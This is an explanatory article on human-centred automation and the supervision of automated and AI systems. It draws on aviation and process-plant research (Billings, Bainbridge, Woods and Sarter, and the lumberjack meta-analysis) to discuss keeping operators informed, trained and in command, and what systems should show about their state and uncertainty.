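# Human-centred automation: keeping the operators of AI systems informed, trained and in control

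## What is human-centred automation?

Human-centred automation is a set of design principles for machines that do part of a job while a person stays responsible for the result. An airline pilot enters a route into a computer that flies most of the way, but the pilot still answers for where the aircraft ends up. A driver who lets the car keep its lane and distance on the motorway still has to account for any collision. When someone asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself through other software) to handle her correspondence, its letters go out under her name. The principles concern what these people need from the machine, its designers and their own trainers to answer for work they did not do themselves.

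Most of the thinking on human-centred automation comes from aviation, where pilots had to work with capable computers early. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, a series of articles from an American engineering organisation, opens with the complaint that researchers forgot a generation of this work as their interest moved from automation to autonomy.

### The basic terms

The word "automation" has taken on various meanings, as the National Academies noted in a chapter on air traffic control. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out. A slightly wider definition, which includes functions that a person could do but may never have done, suits AI systems better.

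Alarms are also a form of automation. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, pointed out that a warning system takes over a monitoring task just as an autopilot takes over a control task, and that designers can choose separately how much of each task to automate. The pilot may therefore monitor an autopilot, or fly the aircraft while a warning system monitors the flying.

Defining automation as the transfer of functions from people to machines makes the change look simpler than it is. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, cites the researcher David Woods for the view that a new automated system also brings new tasks, such as setting it up, along with new mental demands and a new role for the person, who often becomes a supervisor.

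The operator is the person who uses or supervises the automation and is responsible for the result. In supervisory control, the operator sets the goal, monitors the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who did much to define the field, divided this work into six functions in an essay for the HFES, the professional society for human factors research. He doubted that a single model would cover all six, just as nobody expects a single model of management.

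Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Workload is the mental demand of the operator's current tasks relative to their mental capacity. Low workload does not guarantee good situation awareness. For example, a pilot halfway across an ocean may have very little to do and still have only a vague idea of what the aircraft will do next.

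The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 MIT report by Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea machines. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

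The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 the system no longer needs the operator's consent and can act if the operator does not respond. Inagaki concludes that any system at level 6 or above breaks the principle of human-centred automation. He gives the example of a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up, and pulls up by itself if the pilot does not respond. Many pilots would want that system even though it breaks the principle.

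One number is too coarse for most real equipment, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separating four stages, each with its own level:

- Information acquisition, such as radar. At a higher level the machine also filters, as when an airliner holds back the fire bell during takeoff until the aircraft has reached, for example, 400 feet.
- Information analysis, such as a display that predicts where a descent should begin, or a laptop's estimate of its remaining battery life.
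- Decision selection. An airliner's collision-avoidance system picks a manoeuvre and announces "climb, climb, climb"; the pilots should start within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure that it is wrong.
- Action implementation, the actual doing. The same collision-avoidance system ranks low here, because it has no means of moving the controls.

The separation makes it possible to argue for a lot of automation in some functions and little in others. Inagaki recounts that a US National Research Council committee wanted a great deal of automation in gathering and analysing air traffic control information, but wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, with the help of some decision aids.

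Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about complex workplaces, think the levels in these scales predict human performance too poorly to guide design. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist writing about AI, has the more basic objection that the ten levels form a single line, on which more automation always means less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. If he is right, "how much should we automate?" is a badly posed question, although the scale is still a convenient shorthand for who has to consent to what.

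### From a warning to a philosophy

By 1980, cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that the interesting question was now whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. They thought that automation of the flight deck might already have gone past the best level.

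Wiener and Curry disputed the belief that designers could eliminate human error by taking tasks away from people, but they acknowledged the benefits of automation. Airlines had strong economic reasons to automate. By one analysis that Wiener and Curry cited, a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise a major US carrier's profits by 23 per cent. Ground-proximity warnings, which alert a crew when the aircraft is flying towards terrain, had also sharply reduced one kind of accident.

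Wiener and Curry's best example against the belief that automation simply removes error is the loss of a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, off Los Angeles in 1979. It carried a device that detects a loss of engine power just after takeoff and automatically feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although that engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft. The aircraft ditched in the Pacific, and people died. Wiener and Curry observed that the device had triggered the error it was meant to prevent. We can infer little from one accident about how many others such devices had prevented, but it shows that automation can cause errors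 as well as remove them.

Wiener and Curry considered a halt to cockpit automation unrealistic and offered guidelines instead. They thought a pilotless airliner was technically conceivable but politically unacceptable, and they assumed that a crew would be present.

The industry took up a similar worry in 1989, when the Air Transport Association of America, which represented the US airlines, put automation first in its national plan for human factors. Its task force described a period when automating as much as possible had seemed right, and said its fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation". NASA was already moving the same way. The stated aim of the programme behind *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (1990), the record of an October 1989 meeting, was to make flying safer through "human-centered automation technologies".

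Charles Billings, a specialist in aerospace medicine at NASA Ames, tried to supply a philosophy of human-centred automation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Highly automated airliners with two pilots had been flying for ten years, and accident rates had held level or fallen, but Billings argued that a new class of accident had appeared. In some cases a warning device had failed and the crew, used to relying on it, had apparently skipped the check it was meant to back up. In others the automation had worked as designed, but in a mode (a setting that determines what a control or command does) that was incompatible with safe flight. The industry also expected passenger numbers to rise by 75 per cent by the end of the century, so a constant accident rate would have meant more crashes.

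Billings used "human-centred automation" to mean automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. He excluded fully autonomous robots, because no person has a critical role in them once the designers have finished, and fully manual systems, because they contain no automation. Everything between these extremes is a tool, even if it can learn.

Billings gave two reasons for keeping the pilot at the centre. The first was ability. He wrote that people pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and form abstractions, while computers cope with new situations only in narrow and well-understood domains. That was a fair description in 1991, but it is less true now. Lists of what people and machines each do better go back to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, and Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the Fitts list "well out of date", since machines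 have overtaken people on many of its items. The second reason was responsibility, which does not depend on who is better at the task, and Billings based his principles on it.

### The chain from responsibility to intent

Billings assumed that the pilot would remain ultimately responsible for the safety of the flight. From this he derived what he treated as an axiom, that the person responsible for the outcome must be in command. US regulations followed the same reasoning in giving the pilot in command almost unlimited authority. Command requires a practical means of intervening, which a designer can remove without anybody in the cockpit noticing. A later talk on the same principles, reposted as *issues concerning human centered* (2017), includes the remark that a line or two of source code may be enough to remove it.

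Six corollaries follow. To command, the operator must be involved, which means having an active role. For Billings, that role could be flying by hand or managing the people and machines that do the flying. Involvement matters because an operator who has been at a distance from the process will struggle to understand the problem and get back into the process when the machine fails. Lisanne Bainbridge had made this one of her "ironies of automation" in 1983. To be involved, the operator must continuously receive whatever information the responsibility of command requires. Without it, involvement is, in Billings's word, random, because the pilot is not acting in response to the state of the aircraft.

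The third corollary is that the operator must be able to monitor the automation, since flight-critical computers tend to fail in unexpected ways at unexpected times. According to the reposted talk, the operator needs to be told that the machine is still working properly, as well as when it breaks down, because silence can mean either that all is well or that the alarm has failed too.

The fourth corollary is that automation must be predictable, because otherwise the pilot cannot monitor it effectively. The pilot spots failures by comparing what the aircraft does with a mental model of what it normally does. If normal behaviour is hard to foresee, the pilot has nothing to compare with. Some airliners of the 1990s had ten modes for changing altitude, several of which interacted. Automation that changes its own share of the work is clearly harder to predict, and Prinzel lists Billings and Woods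 among those who warned about it.

The fifth corollary is that the automation must also monitor the operator. This does not really follow from the operator being in command. It rests on the separate observation that people fail too, and it is in slight tension with the axiom, because a machine that can detect a pilot's mistake is close to being able to overrule it. The devices Billings had in mind did not go that far. For example, the ground-proximity warning alerted the crew to the terrain but left them to fly the climb.

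Finally, each party must know what the other is trying to do, or neither can tell an error from a change of plan. Before a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, for example, the pilots of a Boeing 757 had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, they began an escape climb at once, but the speed brakes stayed out. It is hard to imagine a crew wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together, and Inagaki argues that a mechanism able to recognise the contradiction could have retracted the brakes and avoided the crash. That mechanism would have had to infer the crew's latest intention and act on it without asking them. Applying the sixth corollary can therefore also lead to designs that depart from the axiom.

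The chain is therefore less deductive than its vocabulary suggests. Its first four corollaries are plausibly necessary for command, but whether they hold is an empirical question. The last two are sensible precautions with their own justification. The whole chain depends on the premise, which Billings took from the airlines and the regulations and did not try to prove. Billings's later NASA report, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), traced the accumulated incidents to automation that was complex, autonomous, tightly coupled and opaque. Those are roughly the properties one would expect to undermine the involvement, information and predictability that the chain requires.

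### Training, choice and the American design standard

The chain has no separate link for training, yet an operator may have every relevant number on the display and still not know what the machine does with them. It also has no separate link for the decision whether to use the automation at all, which is implicit in command but easy to overlook.

Wiener and Curry had already touched on both. They wanted airlines to train, motivate and evaluate crews specifically for monitoring, and they wanted automation to do a task the way its user wants it done. Their example was an autopilot function that followed ground-based navigation stations with so much "wing waggle" that many airline pilots flew coast to coast without it. Later lists include both explicitly. The human-factors textbook by Wickens and colleagues lists keeping people trained alongside keeping them informed and in the loop, as well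 as making automation flexible and adaptive.

The US aviation agency went furthest in turning principles into rules. Its standard cites Billings throughout and, as is usual in such documents, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Principle in Billings | Corresponding rule of the FAA | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in command | Automation may not remove the user from the command role | shall |
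| Involved | Users have an active role with meaningful tasks, at any level of automation | shall |
| Informed | Users learn of malfunctions, potential failures and declining performance | shall |
| Able to monitor | Users can follow the automation's status and trends | shall |
| Predictable | Users know the automation's purpose and how it will affect the operation | shall |
| Automation monitors operator | The system warns of user errors | should |
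| Shared intent | The system keeps users informed of its mode, intent, function and output | should |
| No separate link | Initial training lets users fully understand how the automation functions | should |
| No separate link | Users train for the change from automated to conventional systems | shall |
| No separate link | The user has the final decision on whether to use the automation | should |

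The standard requires that users be in command, but only recommends giving them the choice that command would seem to involve. The rule on overriding the machine is weaker still. The FAA says automation should not be able to veto a user's action without leaving some means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". That exception is reasonable, but it means that the person responsible may not be in command when there are only seconds to act. The standard applies to the design of particular systems and does not set out what the law requires of operators and AI companies.

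### Does the phrase mean anything?

In a 1995 conference paper, "Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?", Sheridan complained that the idea of human-centred automation had become fashionable in many contexts without anyone settling what it meant. He also gave a reason to suspect an oxymoron. Engineers keep a person in an automated system to watch it, supervise it and take over when it fails, but people may do these jobs badly. Automating a task removes the person from the work, and calling the result human-centred may only mean that somebody has been left with the part that suits people least.

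In 2002 he listed ten things that people mean by the phrase and gave an objection to each. *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of slides from The Aerospace Corporation, reproduces the list in adapted form. Several of the objections apply directly to Billings. He objects that people can stay in the control loop only for tasks slower than about one cycle per second, that keeping the operator as the final authority "is not always the safest way", and that operators who are told everything they should want to know will be overwhelmed. Other objections address looser uses of the term. An operator whom the system "empowers" may only feel powerful, and a pleasant job is fine so long as performance does not suffer. Some of the ten meanings also conflict. For example, a designer who does more to make the operator a supervisor of automatic systems will usually find it harder to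 keep the operator in the loop, and the list includes both.

Billings comes closest to defining human-centred automation in the reposted talk. The speaker is evidently Billings, since he describes a career in aerospace medicine and presents the principles as his own. He declines to argue about whether "human-centered", "user-centered" or some other label is best, and keeps "human-centered" because he is comfortable with it. He cares instead about the principles a system has to satisfy. He also grants that good intentions have produced bad systems, quoting Woods: "The road to technology-centered systems is paved with human-centered intentions".

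That answers the charge of vagueness fairly well, because a designer can check whether a pilot is able to tell which mode the autopilot is in. It does much less to answer the other charge, that people are poor monitors and sometimes the less safe authority. Requiring that people be able to monitor a system does not make them better at it, and their decisions do not become safer because they are held responsible. Whether people have these weaknesses is a question of fact that can be tested against evidence from cockpits, cars, hospitals and software.

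Three requirements cover most of the chain, and such evidence can help assess them. The operator should be informed, which means being able to find out what the automation is doing, what it is about to do and whether it is still working. The operator should be trained, which means understanding how the system works and when it fails. Operators outside aviation need this too. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. To use it effectively, the pathologists needed to learn more about its strengths and limitations, and they wanted to know what it was designed to achieve and what data it was trained on. Finally, the operator should be able to decide whether to use the automation, and to take the task back. Sheridan's objection applies most strongly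 to this third requirement, because an operator who is free to decide can decide badly.

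## Why do people lose track of the automation they supervise?

People who supervise a machine are often slower to notice a problem, and worse at dealing with it, than people who have been doing the work by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Billings hoped to prevent it by keeping pilots involved and informed. It has several causes, which need different remedies. For example, an operator who has stopped looking at the display needs different help from one who is watching a display that leaves out the important change.

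### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room look after a continuous industrial process, but it also uses examples from flight decks.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

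Operators keep the skills they need to take over only by using them, and they now rarely control the process themselves. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They used that time to read the instruments and work out what was likely to happen and what they might do about it. An operator who has to take over immediately from an automatic system has no time to prepare and must act on very little information.

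Operators also tend to have to take over at the worst time. If the automatic system can no longer control the process, something has probably gone wrong with the process itself, and the usual actions may not work. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is out of practice and has an emergency to deal with. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

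Even diligent, careful operators can lose track in this way. Suppose an AI agent has handled someone's letters for six months, and she suddenly has to settle a dispute with a supplier herself. She may write as well as ever, but she will have to read the whole exchange to learn what the agent has promised. A person can lose track of the current situation within minutes, whereas skills take months or years to fade, so the loss of awareness is much easier to study in an experiment.

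### Watching a system that usually works

Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automation at all. She cited experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. Even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She inferred that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made their operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

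The half-hour limit applies to watching a display on which almost nothing changes. A pilot on approach to a busy airport has radio calls to answer and checklists to run, so the limit is probably more relevant to a quiet night shift at a plant or the middle of an ocean crossing.

Complacency is a different problem, because even a fresh and alert operator can be complacent. It means checking automation less than its reliability warrants, so whether someone is complacent depends on how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does. For example, suppose checking an AI agent's letter takes one minute and a bad letter, once sent, takes an hour to put right. Checking every letter is worthwhile only if more than one in 60 is bad. If the agent gets one in 100 wrong, a user who sends its letters unread is being sensible. But if a bad letter takes ten hours to put right, the threshold falls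 to one in 600, and the same user is complacent.

Operators rarely know these numbers. They judge a system's reliability mostly by how it performs on ordinary days, but it may be much less reliable on unusual ones. Making the system fail more often could in principle keep operators alert, but Bainbridge rejected this idea because they would stop trusting the system.

Automation bias concerns how people use a machine's output. They may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because software suggests a different one, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who specialises in situation awareness, lists a possible example in slides from 2000. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff at Detroit with its flaps and slats, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed,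 in the wrong position. The automatic system that should have warned the crew had failed. They knew about neither problem, though this outline does not prove that they were relying on the warning.

People who supervise automation usually turn their spare attention to something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compared manual driving with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, and with cars that do nearly all of the driving. Drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness with either kind of automation than when driving manually. The highly automated cars also gave drivers more opportunity to take up other tasks, since drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road.

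The evidence on cars that automate only part of the driving is less consistent. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Even an attentive and suspicious operator may be unable to check the computer. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to judge, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

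Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so that claim is too strong as a general claim. A dispatcher who cannot calculate the best timetable can still see that a proposed one sends two trains onto the same track. The claim holds better where a bad decision looks much like a good one until its consequences appear.

### Automation surprises

An operator can also pay attention and still misunderstand what the machine is doing. David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied this in airliners in the 1990s, using simulator experiments, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists the questions that pilots kept asking about their equipment, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

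An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It starts with a gap between what the crew think the system will do and what they have set it up to do. They may have entered a command that was right for a different mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself because of its internal logic or something its sensors detected. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the crew do not fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

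Woods and Sarter found that crews usually realise they have lost track of the automation when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. They seldom notice from the displays that show the automation's state, so they may find out too late to recover.

MITRE's review of automation accidents and incidents includes a case from Boston on 8 June 1989. A Boeing 767 was approaching the airport on autopilot, using an instrument landing system, which transmits two radio beams. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glide slope marks the path down to it.

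The aircraft overshot the localizer. To get back to it, the captain switched from approach mode to heading select mode, then disengaged the autopilot and followed the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer to satisfy the selected modes. But the aircraft had not yet captured the glide slope, so the flight director was in vertical speed mode and commanded a descent of 1,800 feet per minute, compared with roughly 750 for an airliner on a normal approach. The ground-proximity warning and the control tower alerted the crew, who broke off the landing at about 500 feet, about 17 seconds from the ground at that rate of descent.

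The captain had been solving a lateral problem, while the danger came from the vertical mode. The flight director was working, and a pilot who followed it accurately would have flown towards the ground. Apparently nobody on board recognised the problem until the alerts came.

A similar confusion may have caused an Airbus A320 to crash near Strasbourg in 1992. Endsley lists the crash as a possible mode error, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

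Woods and Sarter object to calling mode errors either human error or machine failure. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes. When they raised these problems with designers, some replied that the system had "performed as designed". That was often true, but it is a poor defence of a design that makes the mistake easy to make and hard to notice.

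Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level by correcting more and more, and the pilots see an aircraft flying normally. When the autopilot nears the limit of its authority, the pilots may suddenly have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy" transfer of control. In a good human crew, the pilot at the controls would have said the aircraft was becoming harder to fly. Bainbridge had described the same effect in process plants, where automatic control can mask a developing fault until nobody can correct it. Designers still have to decide how much a system should show its operator, since a signal for every small correction would soon become a nuisance.

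The need to communicate with the automation also tends to peak when the crew have the least time. As a situation becomes more unusual or urgent, the pilots have more to monitor and discuss, and they may have to reprogram the automation. The automation can therefore add to their work during a difficult approach, even if it reduces it during a quiet cruise.

Woods and Sarter explain how surprises develop but do not say how often they occur. They found that most have no serious consequences, because crews learn which features to avoid and when to switch the automation off. Serious cases tend to need other factors, such as fatigue or an unusual flight. This is consistent with the industry having had many confused pilots and few crashes, but it also means that a good safety record is weak evidence that pilots understand their equipment.

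### Does more automation make recovery harder?

If passivity is part of the problem, people should recover worse from a failure when the automation was doing more of the work. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. Participants had different amounts of control over decisions made with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. The system then failed, and they had to carry on without it.

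Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. A later analysis converted their results into rank correlations, where −1 means that every increase in automation made the outcome worse, 0 means no consistent relationship and +1 means that every increase made it better. The correlation was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure.

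Endsley and David Kaber got a different result when they tested thirty people on a control task at various levels of automation (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). On the same scale, situation awareness rose as automation increased (+0.60), and performance after a failure barely changed (+0.03).

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined these and other results in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The experiments measured different things in different ways, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and averaged the rank correlations.

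| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, though the workload result was borderline. But it also tended to reduce awareness and make recovery harder. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The averages show the direction and consistency of the effects, but not their size. A delay of half a second and a delay of a minute would count the same if both were statistically significant.

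The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This finding has become influential design advice, and it makes psychological sense, since people who choose an action have to think about the situation. But the correlation is less solid than it looks, because the results for the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and Dietrich Manzey, one of the four meta-analysts, had worked on both.

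Most of the experiments also used students, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised system that could leave the steps to them or take over some of the work, at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack model to complex work.

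Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who developed the lumberjack model, disagreed. Their main objection, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), is that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, while the procedure system went on working. The model predicts what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. A more capable aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.

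They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which the crews judged how important various plant parameters were. An experienced operator can tell from general knowledge that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference, and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. Finally, the crews' own ratings of whether they felt out of the loop followed the pattern that the model predicts.

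Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that their critics had misrepresented part of the study, and they kept their sceptical conclusion. They had argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so designers should not expect laboratory results to apply to complex systems.

The objection about the valve seems to me the strongest, and it would explain most of the disagreement, because the two sides were largely measuring different events. The plant study provides some evidence that automation can help professionals with a fault in the process, which is compatible with some laboratory evidence that it hurts people's performance when the automation itself fails. Expertise may also matter, because a licensed crew watching a computer carry out a familiar procedure can probably follow it better than a student with an unfamiliar task. The 2014 meta-analysis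 found no such difference, but only three of its experiments used experts.

A better test would give licensed crews an aid that sometimes recommends the wrong step, and then ask them for the current state of the plant. Without such a test, it is reasonable to assume that the trade-off applies to automation that chooses actions, but we can assume this with less confidence for professional work as a whole. Some later writers are more confident; Johnson (2025), for instance, cites the trade-off as a clear finding of earlier research.

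### Keeping the operator involved

The obvious remedy for passivity is to leave the operator a real part of the decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) describes an experiment in which, under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They also tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than under manual control, so they could keep the final decision and still get some of the benefits of automation.

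An active role has to be useful, though, or it only creates more work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. People may also involve themselves too much. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 human-factors papers, including a laboratory experiment in which the automation was far better than the participants at the task. The participants felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than they needed to. Making operators press a button to approve every action is a poor way to involve them, because it interrupts them without giving them much reason to think.

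Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* that explanations alone will not help people who supervise autonomous AI, because a person who receives an explanation may still have nothing to do except accept or reject the result. They propose replacing one large AI system with many small ones, called interpretable primitives, each with a purpose and method that the operator can easily understand. The operator sets the strategy and priorities and decides which primitives to use, and the primitives do the detailed work.

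To find suitable primitives, the designers interview or observe the people who do the job and record their tasks and the goals behind them. They then arrange these in a hierarchy, with the overall goal at the top and the smallest subtasks at the bottom. Starting from the bottom, they rate each subtask on whether its purpose is clear, whether a person can follow how it produces its result, and whether it is a sensible size to combine with others. If a subtask rates poorly, they move up a level and rate the larger task it belongs to.

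Dettling and colleagues give an example from railway traffic control. A good primitive would find all the trains that a blockage will affect between two given times. A controller can see its purpose, the information it needs and the rule it applies, which is whether a train's planned route crosses the blocked section during that period. The controller would then decide which trains matter most, and could use other primitives to work out the details. "Select the best rerouting strategy" would be a bad primitive because it hides several trade-offs in one step.

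This addresses Bainbridge's complaint that operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks, since the designers choose those tasks deliberately. It should also help operators keep track of the situation, because they need to understand it to set priorities. However, Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested a system with this method, and plan to evaluate performance and acceptance later. Breaking up the work may also make a large AI system less valuable if its best solutions depend on trade-offs that cannot be divided into steps people can understand.

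The most predictable drawback is a loss of speed. Bainbridge noted that if operators are to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. A railway controller who has to choose priorities before the trains get new routes will take longer than a system that does everything itself. When a blockage will last all afternoon, an extra minute may matter less than having a controller who knows what is going on.

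Bainbridge thought operators could shut a process down manually if it could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, thoroughly practised responses could give them more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

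## What should the system tell its operator, and how much?

Transparency is how much a system shows of its state, reasons, intentions and uncertainty. Billings wanted operators to have all the information their responsibility required, but Sheridan objected that so much would overwhelm them. Designers therefore have to choose what to show, and it helps to consider what the operator could do with each piece of information.

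### What an operator may need to know

| Information | Level of situation awareness | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode and action | Perceiving | Notice that the system is doing something unintended |
| Whether it is still working | Perceiving | Take over, or stop relying on it |
| Reasons | Understanding | Spot a bad input or a misunderstood goal |
| Uncertainty | Understanding and predicting | Decide how carefully to check |
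| Closeness to its limits | Understanding and predicting | Prepare to take over |
| Next action | Predicting | Stop a mistake before it happens |

Which information is most useful depends on the situation. The Boston crew who followed their flight director in the wrong mode needed to see which mode it was in and where it was taking them. A detailed account of how the computer calculated its commands would have helped them much less.

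The hardest thing to show may be whether the system is still working, because a frozen display can look just like a working one when nothing is happening. Designers can add something that moves only while the system is running, such as a clock, so that the operator can see when the system stops. But this won't show the operator that a running system is producing wrong answers.

Operators most need to know how close automation is to its limits when it is hiding a problem by compensating for it. An autopilot holding an iced-up aircraft level could show how much of its control authority it has used, and draw attention to the figure only when it passes, say, 70 per cent. The pilots would have some warning of the "bumpy" transfer of control that Woods and Sarter described, without a signal for every small correction.

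The best-known model of transparency, which Jessie Chen and others developed for military computer agents, uses the same three levels. The agent shows its goals and current actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and its predictions and how uncertain they are at the third. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on the model.

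Engineers in some other fields use "transparent" to mean almost the opposite. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point out that a transparent system in remote handling or computer networking is one its users do not notice. They call this "seeing-through" transparency, as opposed to the "seeing-into" transparency that human-factors researchers want. Invisible automation frees the operator's attention for other things, which is sensible if the automation fails safely.

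The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing intended MCAS to be invisible to pilots. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

### One warning in three versions

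A propeller aircraft can pick up ice while approaching an airport. Ice on the wings can make them stall, losing much of their lift, and the pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the tail stall instead. The nose then drops, and the pilot should pull back and retract the flaps. Pulling back during a wing stall would make it worse.

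The simplest icing warning is a light labelled "ICE". The pilot learns that there is a problem but has little time, close to the ground, to work out where the ice is and how it is affecting the aircraft.

A warning with a reason might read "TAIL ICE: elevator response abnormal". The pilot knows which recovery to use and can check the reason against the feel of the controls. If the controls feel normal, the aid may have a bad sensor.

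A warning that includes its reason and confidence might read "TAIL ICE 60%, WING ICE 40%". Most pilots would probably start with the recovery for tail ice, since it is more likely, but they would be readier to switch to the one for wing ice if the aircraft did not respond. At "TAIL ICE 97%", they would have more reason to persist. The number takes time to read, so it is worth including only if it could change what the pilot does.

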